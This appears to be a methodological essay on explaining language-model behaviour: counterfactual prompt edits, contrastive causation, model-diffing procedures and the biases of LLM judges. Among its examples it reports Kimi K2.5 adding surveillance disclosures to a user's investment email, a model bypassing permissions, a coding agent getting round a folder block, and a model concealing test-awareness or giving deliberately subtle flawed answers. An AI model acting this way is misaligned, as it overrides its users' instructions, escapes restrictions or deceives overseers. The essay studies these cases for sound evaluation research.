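The report also claims that Gemma identifies the range correctly in 97% of answers when the names are a and b, but the judge's question cannot establish this. Finally, the report says the names create an expectation that overrides Gemma's arithmetic. The answers do contain correct arithmetic followed by a wrong summary, but the edits test only whether the names affect the summary, not what happens in between.

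### The argument from two prompts to a cause

The inference from a minimal pair to a cause has two premises:

- Premise 1: the two prompts differ only in feature F.
- Premise 2: their behaviour rates differ by more than sampling error can explain.
- Conclusion: on this prompt, F made a difference to how often the model shows the behaviour.

Experiments on people need a further assumption, that the two people or groups are alike in other respects. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that the ideal experiment would compare a case where the effect occurs with the same case as it would have been without the effect. Nobody can observe that second case, so investigators substitute a similar one where the effect is absent. Researchers can come much closer to the ideal with a language model. The weights stay the same between runs, and the model has no memory of the previous run, so only the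 prompt and the random choice of words differ. Researchers can account for the randomness by sampling many answers. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 1, which fails if the edit is confounded.

The conclusion is about a rate, which fits a standard way of extending the idea of a cause to chance events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis held that an event e depends causally on an event c if, without c, the chance of e would have been much lower, even if e could still have happened. Gemma still made the mistake once in 30 answers when the names were a and b, so a particular wrong answer might still have been wrong under those names, though this would have been much less likely.

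The size of the effect also depends on what replaces F. Renaming max and min to a and b cuts the error rate by 83 percentage points, but renaming them to upper and lower cuts it by only 30. Some philosophers make the alternative part of the definition of causation. On Jonathan Schaffer's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a full causal claim has the four-part form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". For instance, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

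### Which question the explanation answers

A minimal pair answers a contrastive question, "Why this rather than that?", in which Lipton calls "that" the foil. His example is a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. Both explanations are correct and do not compete, because they answer different questions.

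According to Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. Gemma's training and the request to explain the script also contribute to the misstated range, but both stay the same when the names are a and b, so they cannot explain why the error rates differ.

The explanation depends on the foil. If someone asks why Gemma makes the mistake more often when explaining the script than when looking for bugs, the answer is the user's request, not the names, since both prompts contain them.

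*Contrastive Explanation*, which formalises Lipton's idea, distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q could have happened but did not, from "Why P but Q?", where P and Q both happened in different situations. People often confuse the two. A minimal pair answers the second question, because the model has run on both prompts. The question of why Gemma wrote 9 rather than 11 in one answer is of the first kind.

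Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to single words. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". They scored each word of the input by how much it favoured "barking" over some alternative. The most relevant word was "dog" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" when the alternative was "walking", which has no negative connotation. Without an alternative, methods of this kind often pick out the last word, "from", which explains little beyond why the next word ends in "-ing".

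### Other prompts and other causes

The argument's conclusion includes the words "on this prompt" because a minimal pair, such as the one for randomNum, supports only a claim about a single case. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes such claims, like "David's smoking caused his cancer", from general claims like "smoking causes cancer".

CHIVE's collection cannot settle the general question either, because it is not a random sample of prompts. Opus selects unexpected behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues build the true claims from edits with large effects. Even if names misled Gemma in many of these cases, they might do so in only a tiny share of the code it processes. The reproducibility test does not help, since it repeats the same kind of edit on the same prompt.

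An investigator can begin to test whether a behaviour is a general habit by trying other prompts. In one of CHIVE's investigations, a model converted a user's code to MATLAB and replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Opus tried other MATLAB prompts, and the sine wave appeared in those too. It never appeared when the target language was R or JavaScript. These results are better evidence of a general habit than any number of edits to the original prompt, but they cover only the prompts Opus tried.

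A large effect from editing F also does not show that F is the only cause, even on the prompt under test, because other causes may have large effects too. The error in randomNum, for example, depends both on the names and on whether the user asks for an explanation or for bugs.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson studied a case in which several reasons contributed to a model's behaviour. They asked Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. Kimi added these concerns to the email in 65% of runs, behaviour the researchers call whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance content with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

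This result shows that the surveillance content as a whole mattered, but not whether it mattered because it was unethical, because it was illegal or because it put investors at risk. The researchers therefore removed the material on one reason at a time. Removing the ethical material reduced whistleblowing to 35%, and removing either the legal or the investor-protection material instead reduced it by about 10 percentage points. Ethics was the strongest single factor, but over half of the whistleblowing remained without it. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of the main factors together.

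### When an edit changes nothing

A feature may be relevant even if removing it has no effect, because something else in the prompt may produce the same behaviour when the feature is gone. Halpern illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw was plainly a cause, although Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. As Andreas and Günther (2022) note, such cases are also a problem for theories of causation based only on what would have happened without the supposed cause.

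Suppose a user asks a model whether a clause in a contract is enforceable. The message includes the sentences "I'm pretty sure it is" and "My lawyer has already confirmed it". The behaviour is that the answer calls the clause enforceable, and these are the invented rates:

| | Lawyer's view included | Lawyer's view removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's opinion included | 95% | 94% |
| User's opinion removed | 94% | 10% |

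Removing either sentence lowers the rate by 1 percentage point, which is too small to detect with 30 answers. Under CHIVE's rule, both edits would supply false claims, and those labels would be right, since neither edit changes the behaviour. But removing both sentences lowers the rate by 85 points, so a reader would be badly wrong to conclude that the model ignores the opinions of users and lawyers. Once the lawyer's view is gone, removing the user's opinion lowers the rate from 94% to 10%, which shows that the lawyer's view was masking the effect of the user's opinion.

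Halpern's definition handles this example sensibly. Under it, a set of facts is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome and no smaller part of the set meets the definition's conditions. Here the two sentences together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". The definition also allows other facts to be held at their actual values. In the bottle story, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause by itself.

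In the contract example, too, the model might combine the two opinions, or it might rely on the lawyer's and use the user's only when there is nothing better. Both accounts fit the four rates in the table. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to hold some intermediate step inside the network fixed, which editing the prompt can't do.

### Features that matter only together

The opposite pattern occurs when a behaviour needs two features at once, as in the randomNum experiment. The error rate fell from 87% to 17% when Opus replaced only max, and to 7% when it replaced only min. The rate is 3% with the neutral names a and b, so introducing just one of the original names does little, while introducing both produces the error most of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because Opus replaced min with "offset", which hints at what the parameter really does, rather than with a neutral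 name like "b".

To tell these patterns apart, a researcher can remove two features at once and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Let r(AB) be the behaviour rate with both features, r(A) and r(B) the rates with only one, and r(0) the rate with neither. The joint effect is r(AB) − r(0), and the sum of the separate effects is [r(AB) − r(B)] + [r(AB) − r(A)].

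| Example | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (invented) | 85 points | 1 + 1 = 2 points |
| randomNum | 83 points | 70 + 80 = 150 points |

If the features acted independently and their effects added up, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate ones. A joint effect much larger than the sum suggests that either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, while a much smaller one suggests that both are needed. Here the sum is 150 points because each name accounts for nearly all of the error, so it makes no sense to ask what share is due to each.

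An edit can appear to have no effect until other features of the prompt are removed. In the whistleblowing study, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden in the original prompt had no effect. Aditya and Gerson report that the same change caused a notable drop in whistleblowing once they had removed several other reasons for it, though in one combination the rate fell only from 18% to 13%. A researcher who tested the country alone would have dismissed it as a cause.

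Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten candidate features can be removed in 1,023 combinations, including 45 pairs, and CHIVE tries at most about 15 edits. Testing each feature in two ways takes fewer edits. Removing features one at a time from the full prompt shows which ones the behaviour depends on, such as max and min. Removing all the candidates and then restoring only one at a time shows which are enough by themselves, such as the opinions about the contract. For ten candidates, this takes 21 edited prompts, but it can still miss a cause. If any two of three cues are enough to produce a behaviour, removing one still leaves enough, and restoring one to the stripped prompt is not enough, so neither edit changes the behaviour.

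A null result can also have simpler explanations. A behaviour that already appears in 95% of answers can hardly become more common, so adding another cue for it will seem to have no effect. The edit may also fail to change what it was meant to change. In one investigation, a user asked Gemma for the best small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. Opus added a requirement that the chatbot must respond in natural language, but Gemma kept recommending models of the same kind. The recommendation might not depend on whether a model can generate text, or it might rest on a false assumption that MiniLM can. The edit states the requirement without correcting that assumption, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

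### Claims about what the model believed

People often explain behaviour by what someone believed or intended, and developers do the same for models. Karvonen and colleagues quote an example from a recent system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They argue that this statement carries an implicit counterfactual, although it appears only to describe a state of the model. It is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the restriction had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. If the model would have gone ahead anyway, its view makes little difference to how dangerous it is.

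Suppose a coding agent gets round a block on a folder, and a researcher wants to test whether it did so because it thought the block was a mistake. The researcher runs the task with two versions of the error message, one attributing the block to a faulty setting and the other to a security policy. If the agent bypasses the block equally often in both, that is evidence against the explanation, provided that the agent took in the difference. If it does so much less often when the message cites a policy, the explanation gains some support. However, changing what a model has reason to believe usually changes several of its beliefs at once. The same result would be expected from an agent that does not care about legitimacy but thinks a security policy makes it more likely to be caught.

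To deal with this problem, Aditya and Gerson looked for edits that would affect the model's behaviour differently depending on its motive. They changed only the recipient of the email about the company in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If its main motive had been public accountability, the rates for reporters and regulators should have been near the top. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company matters. This is plausible, but Kimi may have been responding to the board's right to see the company's internal documents, which a reporter doesn't have. The rates are strong evidence against public accountability as the main motive, but they don't establish which of the other motives is correct.

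Prompt edits can also correct a natural-sounding explanation. In another of CHIVE's investigations, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. The prompt also contained "xqc" as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When Opus changed that setting, Gemma stopped looking up the channel. The streamer's fame, which an observer might assume was the reason, may have played some part but was not enough by itself.

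The investigation of Woodrow Wilson calls for similar care, because the edit measured only the effect of the name. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrides the user's request. This is a reasonable interpretation, since the model has no such knowledge of a fictional person.

Some claims about what a model believes cannot be tested with a clean edit. In a comment included in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers gives two examples. In one, a model refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognised that it is in a safety test, but never mentions this. A researcher would want to compare the test with a version that the model believes is real, but such a version is extremely hard to make when the harm is, for instance, killing a person. Any scenario convincing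 enough would probably differ from the original in much more than its realism, so premise 1 fails.

In the other example, a model knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. Even a good minimal pair might be unusable here, because no judge could reliably answer the yes/no question that defines the behaviour, so there would be no behaviour rates to compare. Researchers can try to detect what the model knows from its activations instead, but Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive. Researchers often take a reading after the model has acted, so it may reflect a trace of having deceived someone rather than an intention to deceive.

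## How a description of many outputs is made and scored

CHIVE's experiments on randomNum explain one mistake on one prompt. A general claim about how Gemma reads code would be a property explanation, which has four parts: a reference distribution of prompts, a predicate, a quantity and a judge. The predicate is a phrase that is true or false of an output, such as "contains a table". The quantity is how often the predicate is true, and the judge decides whether it is true of a particular output.

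Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report a finding with all four parts in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave the same prompts to the stable release and a recent preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The prompts came from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that CHIVE also uses. A pattern-matching program, acting as the judge, found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable release's.

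Changing any part changes the claim. On prompts that ask for a comparison of phones, the preview version would probably use tables far more often, and on requests for poems it might never use one. If the predicate were "has a clear structure", answers with headings but no table would count too. The statement that the preview version "uses tables" could mean that it does so in most answers, which is false, or that it does so more often than the stable version, which is true (20 times as often). The program looks for tables in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, so it would miss a table laid out with spaces that a language model might recognise.

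Because the quantity is an average over prompts, a researcher can estimate it from one answer per prompt, as Kempf and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues needed 30 answers because they wanted the behaviour rate for each version of one prompt.

### Searching for a description

Reading hundreds of outputs to find a good predicate is slow. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned the task into a search. Given two collections of text, D₀ and D₁, they looked for the description that best separates them, as measured by its classification accuracy:

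CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

Here x₀ is a random text from D₀, x₁ is a random text from D₁, and h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if people think the description fits x₁ better than x₀ and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all such pairs. A description that fits both collections equally well scores about 0.5, and one that fits x₁ better in every pair scores 1.

The system had GPT-3 read five texts from each collection and complete a sentence about how the two collections differ. Repeating this with different texts gave 60 candidate descriptions. Another model, the verifier, tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, reading every pair in both orders, and the system returned the best five candidates. The verifier is necessary because GPT-3 saw only ten texts at a time, and a difference it found among them may not hold across the whole collections.

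The researchers tested the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. The best version produced a description close to the human one for 76% of the pairs, while a smaller GPT-3 with no extra training and no verifier did so for 7%. Sometimes the system improved on the accepted description. For example, several research teams had used one dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing, but the system described its two halves as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, which were the sources its compilers had used.

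The system described a set of spam messages as containing more hyperlinks, which suggested that links might cause a spam classifier to mark a message as spam. To test this, the researchers gave a classifier ten of their own messages with links. It marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, scored texts one at a time instead of in pairs. If T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x, then the validity of h is:

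V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

A predicate's validity is the average certainty that it is true of a text in collection A, minus the same average for collection B. A predicate that is clearly true of 30% of A and 10% of B has a validity of 0.2. A valid description may still be useless. If A contains essays with high marks and B essays with low marks, "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity but does not describe their style. Including the user's goal in the instructions to the proposing model raised the share of relevant candidates from 52% to 79%.

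### Applying the search to models

The outputs of two models can also be treated as two collections of text, but differences between their prompts can distort the comparison. If one model mostly received coding questions and the other received requests for stories, the best description would be about the prompts. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o read small batches of these pairs and proposed scales on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judged each pair on each scale, giving 1 if the first model's answer was higher, −1 if it was lower and 0 if there was no difference. A verdict that changed when the answers swapped places counted as 0. The average verdict is the scale's separability score.

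The researchers discarded scales with a separability score below 0.05 or a Cohen's kappa below 0.2. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judges, and is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In one test, Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more bold and italic text, and commented less on ethics. A simple classifier used the verdicts on ten scales to identify which answer came from Llama, and it was right for 80% of new pairs. After a shorter search, accuracy was 74% on writing prompts but 65% on science and coding prompts, so how distinctive a model seems depends on which prompts are used.

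Dunlap and colleagues warn that the method's cheap judges are often wrong and that repeated runs produce different scales. The judges' agreement on whether an answer uses personal pronouns was only 0.32, although a program could count them. In another test, which compared answers by ChatGPT with answers by people, VibeCheck found most of the differences that human annotators had listed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts.

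### Summaries and features

Kempf and colleagues compared two procedures for finding differences between models. Both start with the two models' answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts, and both produce statements of the form "model A does X more than model B". One relies on a language model's summaries and resembles VibeCheck:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists how they differ.
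2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups differences that have similar meanings. "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" therefore end up in the same group.
3. Gemini summarises each group in one description.
4. The program attributes the description to the model that most of the group's differences had named. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

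The other procedure adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. The procedure uses an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the answers of the models being compared, so it also works for models whose internals are not public. The procedure counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature and selects the features whose counts differ most between models. Gemini then labels these features and summarises them in 40 descriptions.

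Jiang and colleagues gave Llama only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?".

### Frequency and accuracy

To test the descriptions, Kempf and colleagues collected both models' answers to another 500 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, read each prompt with the two answers in random order and decided which answer fitted the description better, or neither. It did not know which model the description was about. The verdict vᵢ on prompt i is 1 if the judge picked the model named in the description, −1 if it picked the other model and 0 if it picked neither. For n prompts:

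frequency = (number of verdicts that are 1 or −1) / n

accuracy = (number of verdicts that are 1) / (number of verdicts that are 1 or −1)

Suppose ten prompts give the verdicts 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Four are not zero, so the frequency is 40%. Three of those four are 1, so the accuracy is 75%.

The average of the ten verdicts is (3 − 1)/10, or 0.2. In general, the average equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which here is 0.4 × 0.5. VibeCheck's separability score is an average of this kind, and Kempf and colleagues show that it can be the same for very different descriptions. A description with a frequency of 10% and an accuracy of 100% has an average of 0.1, as does one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 55%, which barely distinguishes the two models.

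Frequency can differ from the share of answers that show a behaviour. If both models used equally good tables in every answer, the judge would pick neither, and the frequency of "uses tables" would be zero. The judge is instructed to try several tie-breakers before picking neither, which probably raises the frequency of descriptions that are a matter of degree, such as "has a clear structure".

### What the comparisons found

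Kempf and colleagues studied three pairs of models. Two of the pairs consisted of an openly available model and a copy that had received further training to give it a known flaw. The third was the pair of Gemini versions. These are some of the descriptions, in shortened form:

| Model described | Procedure | Description | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Summaries | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
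| | Summaries | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Features | Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice as a simple, overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Summaries | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| | Summaries | Repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemini preview | Summaries | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
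| | Features | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| | Summaries | Uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice from the Qwen copy is the most important finding and one of the rarest, with a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Its accuracy is perfect but rests on only 17 verdicts, so the Wilson interval runs from about 82% to 100%. The feature-based description of what seems to be the same flaw has a frequency five times as high. Its predicate is broader, since advice can be counter-intuitive or overconfident without being dangerous.

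Only the summary-based procedure found that the Qwen copy's answers were much shorter. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, with the copy's answers averaging 68.1 and the original model's averaging 495.8.

The two versions of Gemini were harder to tell apart. Descriptions of the altered Qwen and Gemma models had average accuracies above 87%, but for Gemini the averages were 63.4% with summaries and 72.3% with features. The description of the preview version as more clearly structured had an accuracy of 70%, so the judge chose the stable version's answer as the better fit on about 130 of the 500 prompts.

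Jiang and colleagues reported that features reveal larger differences than a language model's summaries, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. Kempf and colleagues later used an improved version of the summary procedure and found the two methods about equal in accuracy and frequency.

Neither procedure found the flaw in the Gemma copy, whose extra training had made it implicitly assume that the user is a woman. The copy did show the flaw when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these from both the copy and the original. Judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the two. Testing 513 promising prompts from a larger sample gave the same result. The description "assumes a female user" is therefore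 true of the copy on some prompts, although the flaw was undetectable over WildChat.

### Abstraction level

The descriptions "uses tables" and "uses pipe characters" refer to almost the same answers, because Markdown uses pipes (vertical bars) and hyphens to draw tables. Their accuracies and frequencies are also nearly equal. They differ in abstraction level, which is roughly how much of an answer someone must read to check the description. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate abstraction level from 1 (particular words or symbols) to 5 (broad habits of reasoning or interaction). The average rating was 3.0 for tables and 1.33 for pipes.

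The more abstract description would still be true if the model started drawing its tables in another notation, but the more concrete one leaves less to the judge's interpretation, and a program can check it. Descriptions become useless at the extremes. "Produces better responses" is too vague to test, and a preference for one punctuation mark may be too trivial to report. Summaries gave more abstract descriptions than features did in all three comparisons, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5.

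Some feature-based descriptions mix claims about wording with claims about content. One for the Qwen copy reported more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Its accuracy was 91.1%, but the harmful actions probably account for that and the connecting words may be irrelevant. A judge gives one verdict on the whole description, so a false or irrelevant clause can go undetected when another clause is true. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system cut off each of GPT-3's descriptions at the first comma or full stop.

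### Testing on new outputs

A description may fit the outputs it came from only by chance. Suppose two models are identical, and a researcher checks 20 answers from each for 100 independent features that each appear in half of all answers. There is an 81% chance that at least one feature's frequency will differ between the two samples by 40 percentage points or more. Measuring the difference again on new answers removes this bias, as it does when a researcher picks the best of many prompt edits.

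In 2023, Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half. Their system proposed descriptions using only one half, and human raters scored those descriptions on the other. All the answers to a given prompt have to go in the same half. Otherwise the two halves will contain similar answers, and a description that only captures a quirk of that prompt can pass the test.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for the side effects of changing a model. A language model reads 20 pairs of answers, each with one from the original model and one from the changed model, and proposes a description of how they differ. Another language model reads the description with one new answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for which model's described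 behaviour the answer matches. The researchers summarise the scores as an AUROC, the chance that a random answer from one model scores above a random answer from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two models' answers perfectly. Because the researchers test up to 135 descriptions at once, they apply a correction that aims to keep false descriptions to 5% of those accepted.

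One of the changed models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed. A language model had proposed all of them after reading real answers, so a convincing description is weak evidence until someone tests it. On prompts that ask for facts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, with an average AUROC of 0.59. The changed model left more blanks and made more factual errors on these prompts. Pope and colleagues add that a description can pass without correctly explaining why the models differ.

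Testing a description on new outputs guards against patterns that appeared in the first sample by chance, but it doesn't catch every error. If the new prompts also come from WildChat, the test provides no evidence about other kinds of prompts. A judge that consistently misreads a description will also misread it when scoring the new outputs.

### Errors by the judge

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how a judge's errors distort a rate. Let θ be the true share of outputs that have a property. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of those outputs that it marks "yes", and its specificity q₀ is the share of the remaining outputs that it marks "no". The share of all outputs that it marks "yes" is then:

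p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

When a behaviour is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the true cases it finds, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The judge correctly marks 0.9% of all answers as harmful and wrongly marks another 4.95%. The measured rate is almost 6%, and about 85% of the answers marked as harmful are harmless.

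*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that reverses the formula: θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). The researcher estimates q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled outputs. In the example, the true values of q₀ and q₁ give an estimate of 1%. But if the researcher puts the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the estimate rises to about 2%, and at 94% it is negative.

Comparing two models removes some of these errors. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, or Youden's J. If J is positive, a poor judge makes the difference look smaller but does not reverse it. This no longer holds when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma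 3 12B. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence.

Kempf and colleagues' design partly checks for false alarms. If the judge had picked models at random in the 17 cases of harmful advice, it would have been wrong about half the time, and the chance of no mistakes would have been 1 in 131,072. Random false alarms therefore cannot explain the result, but a systematic error could, for instance if the judge tended to rate very short answers as careless and therefore dangerous.

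A judge's reliability also depends on the predicate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and a panel of three language models rate answers from 25 models. Across the 25 models, the correlation between the human and machine ratings was 0.63 for guardedness, or how cautious a model is, but only 0.25 for deference. The human ratings of deference were also less consistent with each other, so errors by the machine judges don't fully explain this gap.

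Machine ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, which suggests that the judges mostly measured length. People may have relied on length almost as much. Their ratings correlated with word count at only 0.44, but noise in the ratings lowers that figure, and a standard adjustment using the reliability that Contreras reports raises it to about 0.79.

Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system shows that a language model judge can exaggerate a difference. When the system compared immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, it described Obama's as arguing for the fair treatment of immigrants. Its language model scored the validity of this description at 0.35, but human raters scored it at 0.16. For a description about legroom complaints in airline reviews, the scores were 0.38 and 0.16. The model scored the half of the texts that the system had used to generate the descriptions,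 which may explain part of the gap.

Using several judges helps only if researchers measure their agreement properly. If two judges each mark a random 3% of outputs as harmful, they will agree on about 94% of outputs even though their verdicts contain no information. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be about zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in safety ratings, where judges mostly answered "safe" and raw agreement made them look far more consistent than they were.

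Some disagreements arise because the predicate itself is unclear. While investigating the Gemma copy, Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles that recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the same judge decided that only one of them assumed a female reader. On English prompts, two judges disagreed about which model made the assumption more often. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2022 that human annotators from different social backgrounds also disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, so the measured rate of offensive outputs depends partly on who the annotators are.

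### Two models or two inputs

VibeCheck and the procedures that Kempf and colleagues tested compare different models' answers to the same prompt, whereas a minimal pair compares one model's answers to two versions of a prompt. A judge may compare two answers in both cases, but only a minimal pair tests how the prompt affects the answer. The Qwen copy differs from the original only in its further training, so that training explains why the copy gives more harmful advice, but comparing the two models does not show which words in a prompt lead the copy to give it. Llama and GPT-4 differ in their data, size and training, so comparing them does not isolate a cause in the models either.

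The same search can also compare two inputs to one model. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks, with and without an opening notice that it was being evaluated. With the notice, answers showing structured thinking were 19 percentage points more common, and answers giving formal definitions in an academic tone were 18 points more common. The researchers chose the edit and searched for behaviours that changed, whereas CHIVE starts with a behaviour and searches for an edit that changes it. Part of the effect may come from having any notice, rather than from the mention of evaluation, because the comparison prompts had no notice.

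## What a shared property explains and what it hides

Suppose a user asks a model whether a mole on their arm could be dangerous, and the model gives three warnings and advises them to see a doctor. Someone who knows the model explains that it answered this way because it is cautious. If "cautious" just means that the model often gives answers like this one, the explanation may seem to add nothing. Philosophers have argued about explanations of this form since the seventeenth century, usually with opium as the example.

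### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate in a mock medical examination is asked why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy, and the examiners applaud. In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor sorts the objections to this answer into four groups.

The most common objection is that the answer is circular. If having a dormitive virtue is the same as reliably causing sleep, the candidate has only repeated the question. The philosopher Joseph Glanvill complained in 1665 that explaining why fire burns by citing its heat was "an empty dry return to the Question". Treating the virtue as a separate thing inside the opium avoids the circle but makes the virtue mysterious, because the only evidence for it is the sleep it was meant to explain. Other critics object that the answer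 leaves out the causes, since the opium's chemistry puts people to sleep. A few object only that a power to cause sleep is too specific to be a basic feature of nature. This last objection matters little here, because nobody thinks caution is a basic feature of a neural network.

How serious the circularity is depends on what needs explaining. Taylor contrasts the general claim that opium reliably causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue with the claim that Laura fell asleep on one occasion because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue. Most critics attack the general claim, and the claim about Laura is easier to accept. Similarly, "the model often gives cautious answers because it is cautious" is circular, but "the model gave this cautious answer because it is cautious" is not, because it implies that the model's other answers tend to be cautious too, which might turn out to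 be false.

If the model puts warnings in 95% of its answers to medical questions, the warnings about the mole are expected, and we don't need to look for anything unusual in the user's message. If it puts warnings in only 5% of those answers, either something about this message prompted the warnings or they appeared by chance.

Taylor also considers a contrastive claim, that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura took opium. Similarly, suppose two models receive the same question and only one gives a warning. Calling that model cautious attributes the difference to the model rather than the question, much as "dormitive virtue" at least attributes sleep to the opium rather than to the sleeper or the room.

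### What a disposition adds to a record

Philosophers call properties such as fragility dispositions. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. A disposition therefore goes beyond a record of past events, and can show that a pattern in the record is not an accident. Taylor gives an example that Alexander Bird took from Hans Reichenbach. No ten-ton sphere of gold or uranium exists. The lack of a gold sphere is an accident, since someone could make one, but the lack of a uranium sphere is not, because uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction and explode before it reaches that mass.

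Suppose the logs of two chatbots show that neither has ever given instructions for making a nerve agent. Nobody has asked the first chatbot for them, while the second has refused 300 requests. Only the second log is evidence of a disposition to refuse. To find out whether the first chatbot would give the instructions, a researcher has to ask it for them.

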